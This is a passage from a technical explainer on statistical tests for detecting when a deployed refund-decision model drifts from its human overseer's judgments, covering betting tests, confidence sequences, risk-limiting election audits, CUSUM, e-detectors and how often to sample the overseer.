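The SPRT requires the retailer to name the rate it fears. A betting test requires only the tolerated rate, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out its general form. The retailer starts with $1 of imaginary money. Before each fresh answer, it bets that the overseer will disagree with the model, at odds that would be fair if she disagreed 8% of the time. The loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and each answer multiplies the retailer's wealth by

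1 + λ(loss − 0.08).

The number λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is 0, the retailer bets nothing. If λ is 12.5, it bets everything, so a disagreement multiplies its wealth by 12.5 and an agreement leaves it with nothing. A moderate choice is λ = 1/0.92, or about 1.087, which doubles its wealth after a disagreement and cuts it by about 8.7% after an agreement.

Suppose the first two answers are agreements, which reduce the $1 to $0.91 and then $0.83. A disagreement then doubles it to $1.67, and an agreement reduces it to $1.52. Two more disagreements raise it to $3.04 and then $6.09, and two more agreements reduce it to $5.56 and then $5.08. After these eight answers, the retailer has made money by betting against the claim that the model is sound, but not enough to raise the alarm.

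The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the disagreement rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.913 = 1, so the retailer's expected wealth stays the same. Suppose 1,000 retailers with sound models start with $1 each, and each retailer stops betting if its wealth reaches $20. Because the bets are fair, the retailers' total wealth remains $1,000 on average, however long they play. On average, then, at most 50 of them can have reached $20. The general result, that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, is called Ville's inequality.

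The retailer can inspect the result after every answer because the guarantee includes the word "ever". It can stop early, or continue for another week because the evidence looks promising, without exceeding the 5% limit. If the retailer instead repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after each answer and stopped at the first significant result, a model with a rate of exactly 8% would almost certainly fail eventually.

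With λ = 1.087, the multipliers equal those of the likelihood ratio for 16% against 8%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out more generally that every likelihood ratio is the wealth of some bettor. If the model is stale, the wealth reaches $20 after about 87 answers on average. If the model is sound, the wealth usually dwindles away, but this bet never lets us conclude that the model is sound.

Choosing λ badly makes the test slow but does not cause more false alarms. If the true rate is 12%, the bet designed for 16% gains only 0.0031 nats per answer and takes about 960 answers to reach $20. The best bet for a true rate p has λ = (p − 0.08)/(0.08 × 0.92). For 12%, λ is 0.54 and the bet would take about 314 answers. The retailer can hedge by putting 50 cents on each of these two bets and adding up the winnings. The alarm then comes after at most about 387 answers if the true rate is 12% and 107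 if it is 16%. The retailer can also adjust λ as the answers come in, as long as it sets each bet's size before seeing the answer.

Betting tests have two further advantages when a person makes the judgments. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, so predicting a full refund could count as half wrong if she would have given a partial one. Her answers also need not be independent. The false-alarm limit holds even if the chance of a disagreement depends on her earlier answers, as long as that chance never exceeds 8% on the next randomly chosen case.

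### A range for the disagreement rate

The retailer may want to estimate the disagreement rate as well as test whether it is above 8%. It can do this by playing the same game against every possible rate at once, starting each game with $1. After each answer, the rates against which it has not yet won $20 form a range of plausible values. These successive ranges are called a confidence sequence, and there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate only if the number of answers is fixed in advance.

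The stronger guarantee makes the range wider. Suppose the retailer spreads its bets against each rate evenly over all the alternatives, and 16 of the first 100 answers are disagreements. The confidence sequence then runs from 6.5% to 30%, while an ordinary interval runs from about 9% to 23%. The sequence still includes the tolerated rate of 8%, so it would not raise an alarm, whereas the bet aimed at 16% would have turned $1 into $31. After 400 answers with 64 disagreements, the sequence would narrow to 10.3% to 23%, which excludes 8%.

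### Presuming the result wrong: election audits

The betting test against 8% presumes that the model is sound and leaves it in service until the evidence shows otherwise. Election auditors start from the opposite presumption in a risk-limiting audit. They examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and if they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, state that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit approves the result with probability at most α, the risk limit. Counting errors that would not change the winner do not matter.

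Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, carry out such audits with confidence sequences. They count a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half, so the reported winner won if the average over all ballots exceeds one half. The null hypothesis is that the average is at most one half. The auditors approve the result once the current interval in the confidence sequence lies entirely above one half. In a simulated audit of the 2019 Canadian federal election in Waterloo, Ontario, this took about 160 of the 63,708 ballots. Officials may also stop the audit at any point and count every ballot by hand, which cannot increase the risk of approving a wrong result.

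The Waterloo audit looks only at the votes on the sampled ballots. A ballot-comparison audit also uses the machine's reading of each one (its cast vote record). *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) explains that the voting system must first commit to its readings, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The auditors draw a record at random, look up its ballot in the manifest (a list of which ballots are stored where), and read the paper ballot themselves. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends that they write down what they see and compare it with the machine's reading only later. This is the same precaution as hiding the prediction from the head of customer service.

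The audit then grades each mismatch by how many votes it added to the reported winner's margin. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner and the paper shows a vote for the loser, correcting the record shrinks the margin by two votes, so the mismatch is a two-vote overstatement. If the paper is blank, the mismatch is a one-vote overstatement. Errors in the other direction are understatements, and they count in favor of the reported result. According to *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), a method based on these grades underlies the audits that the law requires in most Colorado counties.

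A rough calculation shows why matching ballots to their records saves so much work. Suppose the reported margin is 1% of the ballots. For the result to be wrong, overstatements must total at least 1% of the ballots. Each ballot can contribute at most two votes, so at least 0.5% of the ballots must have been misread. In that case, the probability that 598 random ballots all match their records is below 5%. This is the zero-mistake rule again, with 0.5% in place of 1%. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites a figure of around 1,200 ballots for a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit. The larger number probably allows for a few harmless mismatches. Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots needed in a comparison audit but quadruples it in an audit that uses only the votes.

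The refund system also gets more evidence by comparing each of the overseer's answers with the prediction for that case. If her new strictness raises her refusals from 30% to 38% of cases, this comparison yields 0.0345 nats of evidence per answer, while a retailer that tracked only her refusal rate would get 0.015.

### What an audit of predictions needs

Karov and Naor list three assumptions behind risk-limiting audits, and each has a counterpart in the refund system. The paper ballots must reflect what the voters wanted, just as the overseer must actually read the cases. The auditors must choose ballots at random, because anyone who can predict their choice can hide errors in the ballots they won't check. The auditors must also know how many ballots there are. Similarly, the retailer must keep a complete log of decisions, because a sample from the log can't show what the system did with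 requests it never logged.

Election research shows how easily this last assumption can fail. Some machines shuffle ballots to protect voters' privacy, which makes it slow to find the paper that matches a given record. Fuller and colleagues therefore have auditors draw a paper ballot at random, read the identifier printed on it and look up the record. But if several ballots share an identifier, some records may match no ballot, and a cheat could fill them with false votes that the audit would never check. So the method also tests for duplicate identifiers. Similarly, if the retailer drew its sample from the overseer's inbox instead of the decision log, the audit would miss decisions that never reached her inbox.

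The test also needs a rule for missing answers. Election auditors replace a ballot they cannot find with an unfavorable one, which *MERGE* (2024) describes as generally a vote for the strongest loser. A retailer that presumes its model is stale can likewise count a sampled case as a disagreement if the overseer never answers it. Otherwise, she could skip the difficult cases and the model would pass the test on the easy ones alone.

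### Choosing which side must prove its case

To presume the model stale, the retailer bets against a disagreement rate of 16% or more. The formula is the same, except that 0.16 replaces 0.08 and λ is about −0.595. A disagreement halves the wealth, and an agreement increases it by about 9.5%. The retailer declares the model sound when the wealth reaches $20. If the model is stale, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening to at most 5%.

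If the true rate is 8%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0282 per answer on average. Clearing the presumption means reaching ln 20, or 2.996, which takes about 106 answers, a little over five days. For a slightly worse model with a rate of 10%, which the retailer might well be content with, it takes about 240 answers, or twelve days.

The retailer can also play both games at once, betting against 8% and against 16%, and go by whichever reaches $20 first. With the bets described here, this is exactly the SPRT with thresholds of 20 and 1/20. The SPRT also allows a different error rate for each verdict. If the retailer still accepts a 5% chance of calling a sound model stale but only a 1% chance of passing a stale one, passing a model takes more evidence. The average audit then grows from 94 answers to about 148 for a sound model, but only from 77 to about 84 for a stale one.

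The better presumption depends on which mistake is worse. Sadhuka and colleagues presume that an AI agent's attempt will succeed, and limit the chance of stopping a good one. This suits their purpose because stopping a good attempt loses a correct answer, while letting a bad one run mainly wastes computing time. On one dataset, their method kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. They note that a user more worried about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses.

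For refunds, the retailer can reasonably presume that the model is still right. A stale model makes about 80 additional wrong decisions a day, but the retailer can put most of them right with an apology and a payment. If the same system decided which customers to report to the police, the retailer should presume the model stale after every credible sign of a change, and send the cases to the head of customer service until a test showed that the model was still right.

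Whether a retailer presumes the model sound or stale matters most when the overseer gives few answers. If she goes on leave for a month, a retailer that presumes the model sound keeps it running, however much her standards may have changed, while one that presumes it stale would have to suspend it or find someone with the authority to answer in her place.

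## Watching continuously for a change

An audit shows whether the overseer model is right this week. The head of customer service could change her mind in any week, without announcing it and perhaps without noticing, so the retailer also needs a test that runs for as long as the system does. Statisticians call this problem sequential, or quickest, change detection. In the refund example, the disagreement rate rises from 8% to 16% at some unknown answer. A good test raises an alarm soon after the rise and rarely before it.

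### Why repeating the audit fails

The retailer could start a new audit whenever the last one passes the model. With both error rates at 5%, an audit of a sound model takes about 94 answers, and one audit in 20 wrongly fails it, so there is a false alarm about every 1,880 answers, or about four a year. Evidence from before a change can also delay detection. The sum of evidence is usually below zero while the model is sound, and the answers after a change must first bring it back to zero. From −1.5, that takes about 43 answers, unless the audit passes the now stale model before then.

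A single test that never ends has a worse form of the same problem. Suppose the retailer starts the betting test with $1 at launch and the model stays sound for 100 days. After 2,000 answers, the test's wealth is less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar (its log is about −56). If the overseer then changes her standards, the wealth takes another 1,725 answers, or 86 days, to reach $20. Averaging all the answers since launch is no better, because after 100 stale answers the overall disagreement rate has risen only from 8% to 8.4%.

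On top of this dilution, repeating an ordinary significance test every day produces extra false alarms. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a standard confidence bound set to fail 10% of the time. Its failure rate stayed within 10% when the bound was checked once, but quickly exceeded that when it was rechecked as data came in. One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i². If the retailer allows 5% in total, the test on day 100 is allowed an error rate of only 0.0003%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the corrected bounds were much looser than the betting-based ones.

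### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, removes the deficit by never letting the evidence fall below zero. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. If W is the current evidence and ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest answer, the update is

W_new = max(0, W_old + ℓ).

As before, ℓ is +0.693 for a disagreement and −0.091 for an agreement. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. CUSUM is in effect a series of SPRTs with a lower threshold of zero. Each test ends as soon as the evidence favors a sound model, and the next begins immediately.

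Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the same rule by treating the date of the change as unknown. For each possible date, they add up the log-likelihood ratios from that date onward. The CUSUM statistic is the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative. Each new answer adds the same term to every sum, so the retailer needs to store only the largest.

The table shows an invented run of ten days with a threshold of 5.4. We add each day's evidence in one step to keep the table short. The overseer changes her standards after day 4.

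| Day | Disagreements in 20 answers | Day's evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.32 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.25 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 5 | +2.10 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 3 | +0.53 | 3.70 |
| 9 | 4 | +1.32 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 3 | +0.53 | 5.55 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no single day was remarkable.

### Run length and delay

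A continuous test of this kind always raises a false alarm eventually, so the important measure is its average run length, the expected number of answers before a false alarm if nothing changes. At 20 answers a day, an average run length of 10,000 is 500 days.

A test may detect a change faster at some moments than at others, so its speed is usually measured by its worst case. Lorden's measure, from 1971, is the expected delay when the change comes at the least favorable moment, after the least favorable answers. For CUSUM, the least favorable answers are any that leave W at zero. Pollak's later measure also assumes the least favorable moment but averages over the earlier answers. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the least favorable earlier answers.

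Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by his measure, meaning that no test with the same run length has a noticeably shorter delay when false alarms are very rare. In 1986, Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at every run length. Both proofs assume that the disagreement rates before and after the change are known. The optimal delay follows a simple first-order rule:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per answer.

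For a run length of 10,000 in the refund example, that is 9.21/0.0345, or about 267 answers.

The rule becomes accurate only as the run length grows toward infinity, and at 10,000 it is far too cautious. Its threshold of h = ln 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 answers, but we calculate that the actual average is about 470,000, or 64 years. Lowering h to 5.4 reduces the average to about 10,000, and the worst-case delay is then about 136 answers, or a week. The rule is more reliable for estimating how a change in the settings affects the delay. Doubling the run length adds ln 2/0.0345, or about 20 answers, to the delay, so one more day of delay halves the frequency of false alarms.

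A Shewhart chart uses only the latest measurement or batch. One that raises an alarm on any day with six or more disagreements would give a false alarm every 263 days and take an average of 11.5 days to notice a change to 16%. CUSUM gives about half as many false alarms and takes a week to notice the same change. According to Xie and colleagues, the Shewhart chart is still best for maximizing the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change, which could matter if the change is large enough to show in one batch.

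The real disagreement rate may not be 8% or 16%. With h at 5.4, Wald's approximations give these averages for CUSUM:

| True disagreement rate | Answers before an alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 70 |
| 12% | 420 | 21 |
| 16% | 136 | 7 |
| 24% | 55 | 3 |

A CUSUM works fairly well even if its designer misjudges the size of the change. One designed for a rise to 12%, with the same run length, would detect that rise in about 370 answers instead of 420. Misjudging the baseline does much more harm. If the sound model's true rate is 10%, the retailer will get a false alarm every ten weeks instead of every 16 months.

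### Using a guess about how often she changes

Shiryaev's approach, from the early 1960s, treats the date of the change as random. It assumes that the overseer has the same small probability ρ of changing before each answer, and it keeps track of the probability that she has already changed. If the odds of a change are R before an answer, the odds afterwards are

R_new = (R_old + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the answer.

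The retailer raises the alarm when the probability that a change has occurred reaches, say, 95%. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*, this test has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm if the assumed rate of change is correct.

This approach gives the probability that an alarm is real, which the average run length alone does not. Suppose the overseer changes her standards once a year on average and the run length is 500 days. The probability that a false alarm comes before her first change is then 365/(365 + 500), or 42%. If she changes once a decade, it rises to 88%. Reducing it to 5% for an overseer who changes once a year requires a run length of 19 years, or about 139,000 answers, but this delays detection by only about 76 answers, or four days.

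Estimating ρ is difficult. A retailer with 200 regional managers and ten years of records could estimate how often managers change their standards. For one overseer who has changed once, or never, any value is a guess. A bad guess does only moderate harm, though. Assuming one change in ten years when the true rate is one a year delays the alarm by ln 10/0.0345, or about 67 answers.

Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that if the date is simply unknown, with no probabilities attached, the probability of a false alarm is not even well defined. The average run length is the usual substitute. The Shiryaev-Roberts test is what remains of Shiryaev's test in this situation. Dividing the odds R by ρ and letting ρ shrink to zero gives a statistic T with the update

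T_new = (T_old + 1) × likelihood ratio of the answer.

CUSUM takes the largest of the likelihood ratios for all possible dates of the change, whereas Shiryaev-Roberts adds them up. Both tests suit an overseer who changes rarely and at unknown times. Shiryaev's test is better if the retailer has a defensible estimate of how often the overseer changes. If the date of a change is known, a one-off audit from that date is enough.

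### Building the test from bets

The threshold of 5.4 depends on assuming that a sound model disagrees with the overseer exactly 8% of the time and that each answer is independent of the others. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) removes most of these assumptions by building change detection from betting tests.

Imagine that before each answer, a new bettor arrives with $1 and starts betting against the 8% rate. All the bettors place the same bets as in the one-off test, so their wealth rises and falls in the same proportion. Their total wealth is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, and the wealth of the richest bettor is the CUSUM statistic before taking logarithms. No matter when the overseer changes her standards, one bettor will have just arrived with $1 and no losses from before the change.

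The bettors bring in $1 per answer. If the model is sound, their bets are fair at best, so after n answers they have at most n dollars between them on average. Shin and colleagues call any statistic with this property an e-detector, provided the property also holds when the retailer uses the data to decide when to stop. This property limits how often false alarms occur. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $10,000, the bettors have at least $10,000 at that moment, so on average they must have brought in at least that much. At $1 per answer, the average run length is therefore at least 10,000 answers.

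This argument uses only the fact that no bettor can expect to profit while the model is sound. It therefore needs only the assumption behind the one-off betting test, that the chance of a disagreement on the next case never exceeds 8%. Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that the average points difference per game starts at −1 or lower and that no game is decided by more than 80 points, and they set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The method raises an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

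Without a precise model of the answers, the retailer cannot tune the CUSUM threshold and must use the guaranteed value of 10,000. CUSUM then takes about 247 answers to detect the rise to 16%. Shiryaev-Roberts takes about 160 from a cold start, because the total wealth is never less than the richest bettor's. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev-Roberts in such cases.

If the size of the change is unknown, the bettors can hedge as in the one-off test, with half of each dollar on the bet for a rise to 16% and half on the bet for 12%. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. Splitting the money delays the alarm by about 20 answers for a rise to 16% and 73 for a rise to 12%, compared with betting everything on the right one. Even a split into ten equal parts would delay the alarm by only about 67 answers for a rise to 16%, because the delay grows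 with the logarithm of the number of parts. The retailer must average the bets, because picking whichever has done best so far would generally void the guarantee.

### A false alarm this year

A rule with an average run length of 10,000 answers can still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first answer with probability one half, and otherwise waits for 20,000 answers, has that average. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors can't behave this way, because the chance that an e-detector with threshold b raises a false alarm within the first t answers is at most t/b. With a threshold of 10,000, that is at most 6% in the first month, when the retailer collects 600 answers. Ramdas also proves a converse. If, for every stopping point, a rule keeps the chance of an earlier false alarm below 1/b times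 the expected number of answers by that point, then the rule is equivalent to comparing some e-detector with b.

Neither guarantee implies the other. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives the example of an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any of the first γ answers. The chance of an alarm by answer t is t/γ, but the average run length is about γ/2.

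The limit rises over longer periods. In a year of 7,300 answers, the t/b limit for a threshold of 10,000 is 73%. CUSUM's run lengths are roughly exponentially distributed, so if they average 10,000 answers, the actual chance of a false alarm that year is about 52%. A retailer that wants at most a 5% chance needs a threshold of 146,000, which adds about 78 answers to the detection delay.

Users who want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later bettors less money, so that all the stakes together never exceed $1. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give bettor number s an amount proportional to 1/(s × ln²(es)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Later changes then take longer to detect, because later bettors start with less money. In the refund example, this adds up to about 400 answers, or 20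 days, for a change after a year. An average run length is a more sensible target for the retailer, because a false alarm leads to a few days of checking. Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is easier to justify if an alarm shuts down something that is hard to restart.

It also matters whether the retailer counts answers or days. Ramdas describes an "exposure clock" that advances only when the system collects a sample. If the head of customer service goes away for a month, the clock stops, and the risk of a false alarm does not grow. A run length of 10,000 answers lasts 500 days at 20 questions a day. Asking only ten a day doubles that to 1,000 days, but it also doubles the number of days needed to detect a change.

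### Ignoring harmless shifts

Many changes around a deployed model do no harm. If the retailer starts selling garden furniture, the mix of refund requests will change, but the overseer model may handle the new requests just as well. A test that compares this month's requests with last month's would raise an alarm anyway. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on a measure of harm the user chooses, such as the error rate, and on how much extra harm the user will tolerate.

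The test checks whether the model's error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance. It uses a labelled sample collected before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the original error rate. During deployment, it uses a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on the current error rate, and it updates this bound as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike plain CUSUM, the test accounts for uncertainty in the original error rate.

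In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits was tested on distorted images, with a tolerance of a ten-percentage-point rise in its error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate by that much. Shifting and stretching them did, although this distortion looks the mildest to people. A test of the inputs alone could not have shown which distortions would exceed the tolerance.

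The allowance for uncertainty makes the test slow. If the baseline sample puts the original rate below 10% and the retailer tolerates another two points, the lower bound has to exceed 12%. In the earlier confidence sequence example, the lower bound was only 10.3% after 64 disagreements in 400 answers. The retailer would therefore need well over 400 answers to detect a rise to 16%.

If the error rate may drift, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average expected error rate since monitoring began. Earlier answers dilute this average, so after 2,000 sound answers, it takes 2,000 stale ones to bring it to 12%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point and raising an alarm when any test does, as Lorden proposed. The average run before a false alarm is then at least 1/δ answers, where δ is each test's false alarm rate. Tests at 5% guarantee an average of only 20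 answers, so the retailer would have to run each test at 0.01% to guarantee 10,000.

Two later papers extend this kind of monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses the running risk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate betting test for each candidate decision threshold and marks a threshold as unreliable when its test finds too much risk. The retailer could use this to monitor several confidence cut-offs above which the overseer model decides a refund without her.

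Labels often arrive late, so Podkopaev and Ramdas let the test process them in batches as they become available. If the head of customer service answers Monday's cases on Friday, the alarm comes four days later but the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The retailer has to make sure that the delay is unrelated to the answer. If the head of customer service deals with easy cases at once and leaves the difficult ones until the weekend, the early answers will make the model look better than it is. The retailer can avoid this by adding each day's cases to the test only when all 20 answers are in.

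### Tests that compare the present with the recent past

Some tests need no baseline. A conformal test martingale scores how well each prediction fits the answer and ranks the newest score among all the scores so far. If nothing is changing, every rank is equally likely, and the test bets that some ranks are more likely than others. Repeated low ranks mean recent predictions fit worse than earlier ones, and they make the test's wealth grow.

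Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this method with a change in the mix of classes that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten points. When the change came before monitoring began, the test could not detect it, because all the scores were equally bad. When 100 ordinary cases came first, the test still missed the change in most of 50 runs. It detected sharp changes consistently but had much less power against slow ones, and it behaved much the same whether a slow change was harmful or harmless. Even when the test does respond, its wealth may later decline as the changed state becomes the "new normal". Podkopaev and Ramdas were comparing a rival method with their own, and they used a simple betting scheme that could be improved. A better scheme would still not detect a model that was stale from the start, because the method only tests whether something has changed.

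Saha and Ramdas acknowledge that their detector also cannot distinguish a change at the very start from no change. It assumes that the disagreement rate was constant before the change but does not need to know that rate, so the retailer could use it without having measured a baseline. The detector places a separate group of bets against each possible constant rate and raises an alarm only when even the least successful group has won enough.

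Window methods compare recent answers with older ones or with a fixed limit. The main difficulty is choosing the window's length, because, as Shin and colleagues note, the best length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. A window of 172 answers, the size of the fixed-sample audit for a rise to 16%, would often miss a rise to 12%. A window of 600 would be slow to show the larger rise, because it would still contain many answers from before the rise.

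ADWIN (adaptive windowing) chooses its window length automatically. It keeps extending the window and checks every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. This is useful for a model that retrains itself on recent data, because the window then contains only data from after the change. ADWIN has two drawbacks for the refund system. It also reports improvements, and it treats the new disagreement rate as normal once it has dropped the old answers. If nobody acts on the first alarm, ADWIN may not raise another, whereas CUSUM with a fixed baseline soon would.

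### Gradual change

An overseer may become stricter about opened goods over several months. Suppose the disagreement rate climbs steadily from 8% to 16% over 100 days. CUSUM's evidence for a change falls on average until the rate reaches 11.6% on day 45. We estimate that chance fluctuations typically trigger an alarm about seven weeks after the drift begins, when the rate is about 12%. By then the system has made roughly 1,000 more mismatched decisions than a sound model would have. After a sudden jump to 16%, the alarm would come in about a week, after about 560 extra mismatched decisions.

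The retailer can shorten this delay by adding a bet designed for a small rise. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation of gradual change, where the class mix shifted every 200 cases, a confidence sequence built for changing averages consistently detected the harmful increase. No test can react quickly to a slow change, though, because the early answers provide so little evidence of it. When the rate has risen only to 9%, each answer provides, on average, less than 0.001 nats of evidence against a rate of 8%.

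Updating the baseline makes slow changes even harder to detect. Suppose the retailer resets the tolerated level every month to the previous month's disagreement rate. With the same drift, each month's rate is 2.4 points higher than the last. If the baseline is 8%, the next month's average is 10.4%. This is below the 11.6% at which evidence starts to build up, and it becomes the new baseline. The rate can therefore double in 100 days without any month looking much worse than the one before. The retailer should keep the original baseline and change it only deliberately, for example after retraining the model or after measuring a change in the mix of easy and hard cases.

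### Several odd answers on one bad day

CUSUM's calculated run length assumes independent answers, but an overseer who is ill or in a hurry may give several unusual answers in a row. Suppose she has one such bad day in 20, and disagrees with the model in 30% of cases on bad days and 6.8% on other days. Her overall rate of disagreement is still 8%, but a bad day adds about 2.9 nats to the CUSUM statistic on average, more than half of what an alarm requires. We estimate that false alarms would occur about every two months instead of every 500 days.

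The e-detector's guarantee fails here too. After three odd answers before lunch, the chance of another is well above 8%, so the bettors can expect to profit even though her standards are the same. Treating each day as a single observation fixes this. The loss is then the share of the day's answers that disagree with the model, and the bettors stake their money once a day. They can no longer expect to profit from a run of odd answers within a day, provided that a bad day does not make another one more likely. With a threshold of $500, the average run length is at least 500 days. Daily bets do lose some evidence. If the rate rises to 16% and the answers are independent, the best daily bet gains about 0.47 nats a day, compared with 0.69 for bets on individual answers.

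A retailer with enough data could model the dependence instead. Saha and Ramdas construct a detector for a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each outcome depends only on the previous one. The refund system would have one disagreement rate after an agreement and another after a disagreement, and the detector would look for a change in either. This model accounts for short runs of odd answers but not for a whole month of them. If she is overworked for all of December, her answers may look just like those of someone whose standards have changed, and the retailer will have to find out which it is after the alarm.

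## How many fresh answers to ask for, and when

The tests described so far measure detection delay by the number of fresh answers, but the retailer's losses grow with every day that a stale model is in use. When the disagreement rate rises from 8% to 16%, each day's 1,000 decisions include about 80 more mismatches. Asking the head of customer service more questions each day shortens the delay but takes more of her time. The retailer has to choose how many questions to ask per day, and whether to ask the same number every day.

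### From answers to days

Suppose the retailer accepts one false alarm every 500 days. At 20 answers a day, that is an average run length of 10,000 answers. At five a day it is 2,500, and at 100 a day it is 50,000. The CUSUM thresholds that give these run lengths are about 4.1 for five answers a day, 5.4 for 20 and 7.0 for 100. We calculate these worst-case delays for a rise to 16%:

| Answers a day | Days to detect (first-order rule) | Days to detect (tuned CUSUM) | Extra mismatches before the alarm (tuned CUSUM) |
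|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 19 | 1,550 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 540 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.8 | 150 |

The first-order rule is again too cautious, here by roughly a factor of two, so we use the tuned figures from now on.

Asking five times as many questions a day speeds up detection by less than a factor of five. A test that uses more answers over 500 days has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. Detecting the change takes about 97 answers at five a day, 136 at 20 a day and 182 at 100 a day.

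The benefit of each extra question also shrinks. Suppose the overseer changes her standards every 200 days. Going from five questions a day to 20 requires 3,000 more answers between changes and avoids about 1,000 mismatches, or three answers per mismatch avoided. Going from 20 to 100 requires 16,000 more answers and avoids about 400 mismatches, or 40 answers per mismatch avoided.

Smaller changes can do more total damage because they take much longer to detect. With the same three tests, a rise to 12% goes undetected for about 50 days at five answers a day, 21 days at 20 and a week at 100. The rise adds only 40 mismatches a day, but these add up to about 2,000, 840 and 260 before the alarm.

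### Setting the rate from costs

The retailer can choose a rate by comparing the cost of a wrong prediction, w, with the cost of an answer, a. Let q be the number of answers per day and N the number of answers that the test needs to detect a change. The delay is then N/q days, with 80 extra wrong predictions on each. If a change comes every 200 days, the average daily cost is

a × q + w × 80 × (N/q) / 200.

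The first term grows with q and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

q = √(80 × N × w / (200 × a)).

With N at 136, the best rate is about 7.4 × √(w/a) questions a day. That is about 15 if a wrong prediction costs as much as four answers, and about 74 if it costs as much as 100. A wrong prediction that costs 25 times as much justifies only five times as many questions. The retailer's present rate of 20 a day would be right if a wrong prediction cost as much as about seven answers.

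The formula treats N as fixed, but the threshold has to change with q to keep false alarms at one in 500 days. Allowing for this changes the best rates only slightly, to about 12 and 76. A retailer that uses the guaranteed CUSUM threshold instead of a tuned one needs about 247 answers to detect the change, which raises the best rates to about 20 and 99.

These figures need not be exact, because the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. Asking twice or half as many questions as the formula recommends raises the total by only 25%, so the retailer loses no more than that if it misjudges the ratio of the two costs by a factor of four.

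Several assumptions matter more. The formula assumes that every change doubles the disagreement rate, that the retailer fixes the model as soon as the alarm goes off, and that the system picks cases at random. If changes come every 800 days instead of every 200, the best rate halves. The formula also treats every answer as equally burdensome and equally useful, but the 74th question of the day is probably more of a burden to her than the first and gets less of her attention.

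Finally, the formula counts an answer only as evidence about the model, although an answer might also correct the decision in that case. Asking her would not improve the decisions until the model became stale, because many of the mismatches come from her own wavering. By the simple noise-floor calculation, she departs from her usual answer in 5.3% of cases, while a sound model departs from it in about 3%. If her fresh answer were always right and a mismatch cost as much as 100 answers, each question would save the cost of 0.08 × 100 = 8 answers on average, and the retailer should send her every case and drop the model.

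### Asking more when suspicion rises

At a fixed rate, most questions go to checking a model that is obviously sound. The retailer could instead ask fewer questions while the answers agree with the model and more after disagreements. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) develops such a rule from Shiryaev's test, which tracks the probability that a change has already happened. The rule raises the alarm when this probability passes an upper threshold and skips observations when it is below a lower one.

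The probability still moves during a skipped stretch, because a change could be happening unseen. If p is the current probability and ρ is the assumed chance of a change at each step, a skipped step raises it to

p + (1 − p) × ρ.

The probability creeps up until it reaches the lower threshold, and then the rule starts observing again.

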